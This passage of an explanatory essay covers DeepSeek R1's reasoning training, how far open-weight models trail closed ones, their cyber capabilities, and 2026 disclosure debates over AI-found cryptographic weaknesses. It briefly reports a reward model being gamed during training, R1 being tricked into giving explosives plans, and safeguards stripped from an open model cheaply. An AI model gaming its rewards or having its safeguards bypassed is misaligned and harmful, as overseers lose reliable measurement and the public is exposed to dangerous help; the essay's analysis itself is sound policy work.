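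If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the base model already solves some of the problems. DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, before the training and 77.9% after it. Although nobody had shown the model how to reason, its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers.

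The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and especially on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%).

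In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, which disclosed the cost of the training that turned the base model into R1. DeepSeek had used about 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This leaves out salaries, trial runs on a smaller model, and the base model itself, which had cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Adding reasoning cost about 5% as much as training the base model. The method was therefore cheap to apply, but of little use to a company without a strong base model.

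### What rivals learned from the announcement, the paper and the weights

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning could make models much better at reasoning. It isn't clear how much this helped DeepSeek. Its researchers had published their reinforcement learning algorithm, which compares answers within a group, in 2024, so they may already have been close. Alibaba also released a small reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. Since two Chinese companies got results so soon, others would probably have found a similar method before long even if DeepSeek had withheld R1. OpenAI's real lead was somewhat longer than four months because it had to train o1 before announcing it.

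DeepSeek's paper then made the method public. It lists the training algorithm's settings and the rules for rewards, and describes mistakes that others can avoid. For example, when the team used a learned reward model to reward helpfulness, its scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming. The team therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese labs started building base models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies took just six months to get close to the best downloadable models. Alibaba released the weights of a much larger reasoning model in July 2025, OpenAI released those of gpt-oss-120b in August, and the Chinese company Moonshot released those of Kimi K2 Thinking in November. These dates don't show how much each company took from DeepSeek's paper,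 since some were already working on reasoning.

Copying the weights or the outputs took the least skill. DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1. It made them by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, most of which contained reasoning. This technique, distillation, gives a smaller model much of a larger one's ability without repeating the reinforcement learning. Unlike o1, R1 shows its reasoning, so anyone who ran it could produce similar examples.

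R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, but downloads are a poor measure of use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two downloadable models from 2026 that can do much of the coding work that customers pay Anthropic for.

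Chinese companies may also have copied American models directly. A joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. In DeepSeek's account of R1, however, Guo and colleagues write that the base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They say that some of these pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that the company did not deliberately add such text.

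Even if copied outputs improved the base model, they don't explain much of the jump from 15.6% to 77.9%, because in that step the model learned from its own answers and a program that checked them. Hiding o1's reasoning may have protected OpenAI against distillation, but not against a rival that could produce such reasoning on its own.

### How far behind downloadable models are

The first full-sized copy of GPT-2 appeared about six months after OpenAI announced the model. GPT-3 was far more expensive to train, and researchers waited almost two years, until May 2022, for Meta to offer them the weights of a model of the same size. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI previewed o1 because DeepSeek already had a strong base model and the extra training was cheap.

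Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for particular skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have questions that developers cannot look up. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate for cyber capabilities by the UK government's AI institute.

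| Comparison | Average or estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months | UK institute, in Semafor |
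| Open and closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can tune a model for a well-known test, and the test's questions can get into the training data by accident. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data to prevent such leaks, but still warned that its scores on tests from before 2024 might be too high.

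The difference matters when deciding how long to withhold a paper. By Commey's formula, about 78% of followers would have a substitute by the end of a six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's if the average wait is four months, but only about 49% would if it is nine. With the longer wait, the embargo would protect much more than it seems to on public tests.

### What a copier still needs

A company that has read the R1 paper still needs computing power to test which ideas work and to train the final model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

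Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

L^0.55 · C^0.45,

where L is the amount of research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. A lab with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 35% of the rival's speed. A published method helps such a lab because somebody else has already paid for the failed experiments.

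Data is another obstacle to copying R1. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, which didn't publish the tests they use to check solutions. The team had an older model write programs to generate tests, then kept the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones. Others can read how the team did this, but they have to repeat much of the work. For tasks such as writing, there may be no reliable test.

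The work also takes skilled people. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and many others. One setting they had to choose limits how much the model can change at each training step. Setting it too low hurts the model's performance, and setting it too high can make training unstable. The paper gives the value that worked for DeepSeek, but a team with a different base model may have to find its own.

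### How much a method is worth without a large computer

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing computing power. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credited them with a large part of the recent gains in capability, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

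*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same level a year later with a sixth of the computing power. A leading lab with ten times a follower's computing power and algorithms that are a year better would have a 60-fold total advantage. If it published everything, its advantage would fall to tenfold, still equivalent to about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

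Estimates for real models suggest that followers do better than this. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth of the computing used for GPT-4, yet R1 scores 142 on the Capabilities Index and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps one-eleventh of the computing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed sixfold a year, they would explain only a factor of about 2.3 over that period. Distillation or a focus on familiar tests may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI also calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

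Some methods also help small labs less. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many methods work like this, publishing them helps large rivals much more than small ones. R1's method depends on a strong base model, so its benefits probably also grow with scale to some extent. But distillation passes the results on to small models, which people can use without a large computer or the method itself.

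This affects proposals to control AI through computing power. According to one of them, Plan A, researchers could safely publish algorithms as long as somebody monitored every computer large enough to use them. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with at most 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer. backslashN (2026) fears in *backslashN's Shortform* that developers outside the monitoring could soon have enough computing power for dangerous models, if they don't already. Another commenter replied that the figure covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, publishing algorithms lowers the amount of computing at which monitoring has to start, so a plan with a fixed threshold will gradually stop working.

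Kaplan's article also shows what competitors are willing to share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's record of pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models better. These records let rivals compare progress without revealing how anyone achieved it. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so R1's base model would have had the same pretraining loss before and after DeepSeek trained it to reason.

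### Was DeepSeek less careful than OpenAI?

DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about 28 kinds of harm, half in Chinese and half in English. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was safe, and found that people agreed with more than 95% of the judgements in a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejected questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
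| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |

The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords, has DeepSeek-V3 review the suspicious ones, and withdraws answers that break the rules. It is part of DeepSeek's online service, so people who download the weights don't get it automatically. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives the reviewing model and advised other companies to build a similar filter, but people who want unsafe answers can run the model without one.

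On these figures, DeepSeek's service was about as safe as o1, while the downloaded model was more like GPT-4o. But DeepSeek wrote the 1,120 questions itself. On HELM, an independent platform at Stanford, R1 scored within about two points of o1 on four sets of questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects that the R1 paper's safety evaluations were limited. DeepSeek acknowledged that people could trick R1 into producing dangerous plans, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning made them more workable.

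Releasing the weights probably mattered more than any difference in training, because DeepSeek gave up the control OpenAI kept with o1 over who could use the model and what safeguards applied.

### The spread of cyber capabilities

The House report's clearest warning concerns a later model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the company's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for such work to date. According to the report, someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

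The organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had about five months to fix their software before a comparable model became available to anyone. That was too little time for much open-source software, given the backlog of unpatched flaws.

The committees concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate is less alarming, putting the gap at six to seven months across such skills, but a model can catch up sooner on the one skill attackers need. In October, Epoch AI used Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

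Hackers have also used open-weight models in real attacks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether another model would have worked as well, but DeepSeek could not have noticed an attack run on a downloaded copy or cut off access to it.

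### What American companies gained

Most people who use these models are not attackers. The House committees examined three companies that use them for jobs such as customer service and programming: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each.

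Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. They pay for the computers that run the models, but not for training them. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The committees nonetheless worry about dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The report compares the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace, and warns that modified models are even harder to trace. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the findings rest partly on classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. During the inquiry, Chinese experts cited in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026),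 published by the state outlet Global Times, dismissed it as politically driven and said such measures would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops cooperating. The stronger worry is that companies may not know how a model will behave in unusual situations, which also applies to closed models. The committees want the United States to build its own downloadable models, which would reduce dependence on China but spread capabilities in the same way.

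Openness also exposed R1 to more scrutiny than o1 received. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve the algorithms. He warned that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models. Researchers can examine R1's internal workings and retrain it to see which safeguards survive.

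### Will developers keep releasing their weights?

A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing. In the earlier example of companies A and B, a company lost 3 by publishing because it gave up its lead, but a follower has no lead to give up. It may also gain more than 1, since outsiders improve its models and build products around them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. Luong thinks this openness helps Chinese labs stay close to the leaders despite having less computing power.

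The incentive weakens as a company catches up or needs revenue. The House report mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and says the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an online service. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through an online service.

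## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026: what was published and what was withheld

OpenAI withheld o1's training method from rivals that wanted to build a similar product. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld ways of attacking some of the encryption that protects the internet, though neither company could sell these attacks. Anthropic had published other attacks on encryption in July and November. Whether an attack was published depended a lot on who already relied on the encryption method it weakened.

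Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to show who sent it. Nobody has proved that the methods in common use are secure, so cryptographers trust a method only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. That is why they generally welcome published attacks. But if the mathematics of a method is weak, every program that uses it is weak too, however well it is written. Switching to another method fixes this but can take years across the whole internet.

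### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s governments did most serious cryptography in secret. In the United States much of it was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and breaks other countries' codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the recipient can unlock it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

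In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the engineering society IEEE, warned it in a letter that cryptography papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate committee investigated and agreed. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a few months while it considered the legal risk. At the conference Hellman presented two students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily. The government prosecuted nobody, and the RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

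The government went further that year and used the Invention Secrecy Act to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep quiet about an encryption device he had tried to patent. Some inventors in Seattle received a similar order about a voice scrambler. Breaking such an order could mean two years in prison. Davida and the Seattle inventors took their cases to the press, so far more people probably heard of the inventions than would ever have read the patents. The government lifted both orders before the end of the year.

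Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. In 1981 a study group with members from universities and the NSA proposed that authors send their cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

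Some authors took part, but the scheme failed if anyone with a copy of a paper released it. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977, after the NSA objected. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Gregory Breit's wartime committee had worked partly because physicists feared a German bomb and a few editors controlled publication. The NSA had neither advantage. It was also asking authors to trust it, though it might want to use their discoveries to read other people's messages.

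### Differential cryptanalysis: a secret that lasted sixteen years

Another secret from the same period was kept much better. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of related messages, and they made DES resistant to it. The NSA already knew the technique. After talking to the agency, IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing those reasons would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

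Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. It barely threatened DES, but it broke several other ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced in 1987.

The secrecy did little harm to people who used DES, since they had the defence without knowing it. Designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers with a weakness that IBM or the NSA could have warned them about. Critics also suspected that the NSA had planted a flaw in DES, because the design was unexplained. They were wrong about this, but the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. In 1998 the EFF built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying one key after another.

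Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out an equivalent of RSA in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. The MIT group found it independently four years after Cocks. These intervals of four and sixteen years date from when few people outside governments worked on cryptography and nobody could have an AI model work on it over a weekend.

### July 2026: attacks on methods that nobody depended on

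On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which show that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signature schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could break most of the schemes now in use.

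Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos took about 60 hours to improve on the best attack on HAWK, which had withstood two years of expert review. The estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far too slow to use.

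HAWK's designers heard about the attack in June. Anthropic also sent advance copies to the US government and companies, and asked academics to check the findings. It then released full papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and Mythos's written reasoning about the key idea in the AES attack.

Publication was an easy choice because nobody was using HAWK, and NIST holds its competitions in public so that people can find flaws before a scheme becomes a standard. If Anthropic had withheld the flaw, NIST might have chosen a weak scheme and millions of people might have come to depend on it. Academics also routinely publish attacks on weakened ciphers, because these help them estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

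Publishing also let others check the work. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. Anthropic withheld the details of some other results, including an attack on just over half the rounds of a cipher called LEA, until it understood them better.

Each of the two discoveries cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's prices. The person supervising the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and gave mostly nontechnical direction. Another group with a similar model could therefore have found the attack without much money or specialist knowledge. Anthropic and researchers at three universities also released CryptanalysisBench, a set of problems for measuring how well language models break ciphers. The problems help outsiders track this dangerous ability, but a developer could also use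 them to improve it.

Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects. It wanted academics, governments and companies to discuss this, but the companies had to decide within months.

### November 2026: a theoretical attack on new standards

The second decision concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and which people had begun to adopt. Two of NIST's main standards for it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, including a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

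Outside cryptographers and the US government reviewed the work before it was published. Several of the cryptographers, who received it on 16 November, belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the work itself. The group found that, against the current standards, the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond anyone's reach. But the long-run outlook had changed, because making the keys longer would add less protection against quantum computers than people had believed.

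Defenders could use this information at once. Organisations were choosing new encryption that they would probably keep for years, and the group advised them to pick the highest security level their systems could support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Nobody could have justified the expense of these measures to a board or a standards committee by citing a secret result. The group thought others would probably improve the attack soon, but attackers still have no machine that can run it, so defenders have time to respond.

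Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, took a gloomier view of the same result. In 2022 he had asked why NIST did not choose lattice problems with less structure for an attacker to exploit, even though they require longer keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he expected the field to fall back on those problems, which the new attack does not affect. The review group still wanted organisations to adopt the existing standards, because a much smaller quantum computer can break the older systems those standards would replace.

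### Rumours and a guessed title

Word of the findings got out during the two weeks of private review. On 28 November *The Guardian* described rumours of important cryptographic findings at AI labs. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the same day that it knew of no specific, immediate threat. One rumour was that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA.

Charles Hoskinson, one of the people who had seen the lattice work, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text, but nobody can practically recover the text from a good one. People can still guess the text and check each guess against the hash. Michael DeBono had two AI models, Gemini and Fable, generate plausible titles until one matched. The 16-word title began "Quasi-Polynomial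 Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices".

Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters before computing the hash, then revealing the string later. A hash is an easy way for a lab to establish that it had a result first, as Breit did for physicists with dated manuscripts. But technical titles and abstracts are more predictable than their authors may think, especially to a language model.

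Aaronson thought Anthropic should have released the paper once the rumours started, since the attack threatened nobody yet. Strangers were accusing him of spreading panic because he had mentioned the rumours on his blog. His argument is good for the lattice paper, where a few more days of review were hardly worth the confusion. But releasing it early would not have settled the rumours about encryption already in use, a version of which the companies confirmed within a week. Readers who took the lattice paper for the whole story might have felt safer than they should have.

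### Who reviews a broken cipher?

The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, mostly academics in the United States, Europe and Asia. It offers advice on disclosing a break, telling the people affected and planning for the next one. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group's launch and then clarified that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

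The cryptographers' group is weaker than Breit's committee because no journal editor is waiting for its permission. The biosecurity board that considered the H5N1 papers could not compel anyone either, but it had a government behind it and journals willing to wait. A lab can decline to show the cryptographers its work. They are useful because they know the subject and do not work for the lab, so people are more likely to believe them when they say that an attack is impractical. They can keep that trust only if they will also say when an attack is serious. The group's November assessment covers only the lattice results.

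### December 2026: weaknesses in encryption already in use

On 2 December the NSA advised organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries by AI as well as future quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not yet pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

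*Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports both the urgent advice and the caveat. The two are compatible if switching takes years, because a weakness that is expensive to exploit today can still justify starting the work now, particularly if only a few governments could afford to exploit it. But together they don't make clear whether administrators need to act immediately. The caveat also doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few valuable targets.

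Large technology companies backed the government's advice the same day. Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) lists nine of them, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and notes that their statement was two sentences long and included no date, algorithm or paper. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the companies had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal". When people pressed him about which systems to worry about, he named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, a newer method that is the default in most browsers and phones.

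Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

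The choice makes sense if one asks what defenders would do with the details in each case:

| Weakness in | Who relies on it | Could an attacker use it soon? | What defenders could do with the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK (July) | Nobody yet | No, because there is nothing to attack | Reject the scheme or redesign it |
| Structured lattices (November) | A growing number of organisations | No, because it needs a large quantum computer | Choose other methods or longer keys |
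| Deployed cryptography (December) | Much of the internet | Possibly, with enough computing power | Little beyond switching, which the warning already tells them to do |

Most organisations can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attack works. Those that cannot replace everything at once, such as a bank with 500 systems, also need to know which systems to replace first, but they could have learned that from the name of the affected method. The details of the attack would mainly help cryptographers, who could use them to check whether related methods are also weak.

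The vagueness did other harm. The 2 December announcement set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. But Google and Mozilla, whose browsers connect people to much of the web, sped up their own switch. Briefing such companies first, in confidence, was standard coordinated disclosure, except that nobody set a date for publishing the rest.

Reports on 7 and 8 December added some details. The *New York Times* reported on 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) interprets the same report as describing a flaw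 in only one version of the method, which an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. If only a weaker version is affected, many of the people who panicked had less reason to, but the companies have not publicly settled the question.

### The reported request to pause research

The government may have asked the labs to pause some research, not just to withhold results. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its models away from mathematics that might break encryption. The *New York Times* then reported, on 3 December, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work.

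On 6 December, Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

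Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported the same day that all three companies had paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The NSA was also considering three lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

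On 8 December, as Barrett reported, the NSA replied that it was not slowing AI and disputed the accounts of a pause. Its denial that it was slowing AI would still be true if it had asked only for a halt to code-breaking. The reported dates are hard to reconcile. If the NSA asked in October for a pause, OpenAI either had not yet received the request when it replicated the weakness in November or carried on regardless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sound as if he was resisting pressure when he told a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about "who sees what when" in this area.

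The NSA's influence over unreleased models had been growing for months. *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter from Senator Budd's office, describes an executive order that set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to every model on the market, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

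A clearance rule would go well beyond the 1981 review scheme, which let cryptographers do the research, submit the paper and still refuse to change it. Without a clearance, they could not do the research at all. This is a little like review before funding in biology, which also prevents some results from being produced. The government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but it now has to persuade only a few companies, whose models are too expensive for most people to copy. The rule could also shut out many of the companies' own staff. One source told Reuters that foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their work and then forbid them to read it.

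The NSA is probably better qualified than any other American agency to judge such findings. But it also breaks codes, and seeing a new weakness first would give it a chance to exploit it against foreign targets before anyone fixed it. Its advice in December is evidence against the suspicion that it would do so, because if organisations abroad follow that advice, the NSA loses access to some of their traffic. It may have given the advice because it puts defence first, or because it expects other governments to find the same weakness soon.

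### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to treating withholding results and pausing research as the same policy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if defenders need time. It opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, because adversaries may make them anyway. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, as the article discloses, because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. The joint statement cites her in support of continued testing.

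The argument for a pause is that a discovery nobody has made cannot leak. A working attack on common encryption would be among the most valuable things a foreign spy could steal from an AI company, and the intelligence officials' fear of Chinese theft is reasonable. Careful disclosure doesn't stop a spy who is already inside the company. A lab that stops looking for attacks removes this risk, but it also gives up the chance to warn people about weaknesses. In December, many organisations began switching encryption sooner than planned because two labs had looked for such weaknesses.

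A pause therefore helps more the longer adversaries would need to find the weakness themselves. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate is right for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. If the gap is instead seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models in general, the share is less than a third.

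Better security inside the labs would avoid some of this trade-off, since it makes theft harder without slowing discovery. The companies say they have tightened their security, but outsiders cannot judge by how much.

### What two separate discoveries imply

If only Anthropic or only OpenAI had found the weakness, it might have been luck that couldn't be repeated. Since a second lab found it within a month or two, labs with models that good are more likely to take months, on average, than the sixteen years that differential cryptanalysis took.

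The meaning of the short gap depends on whether OpenAI knew there was something to find. The joint statement says the companies found weaknesses separately, and the *New York Times* says OpenAI replicated Anthropic's. Both can be true if OpenAI heard only a rumour and worked out the rest. In that case, the gap measures how quickly a lab succeeds once it has a reason to look, and a lab with no hint would probably take longer. But the hint was public by 8 December. It revealed more than the missing papers from which Flerov inferred that a bomb was worth working on, because readers in 2026 also learned roughly which branch of mathematics to try.

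The joint statement does not say that the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, any particular flaw is less likely to be rediscovered, but many more are probably still undiscovered. Withholding two flaws would then do little to protect the method, because a third lab may find another.

Commey's formula, extended to several groups, gives a rough idea of how long the secret might last. Suppose *n* other groups are each looking for the weakness, and each would find it after an average of *w* months. If they search independently and the chance of success stays constant, the probability that none of them finds it within *T* months is

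e^(−nT/w).

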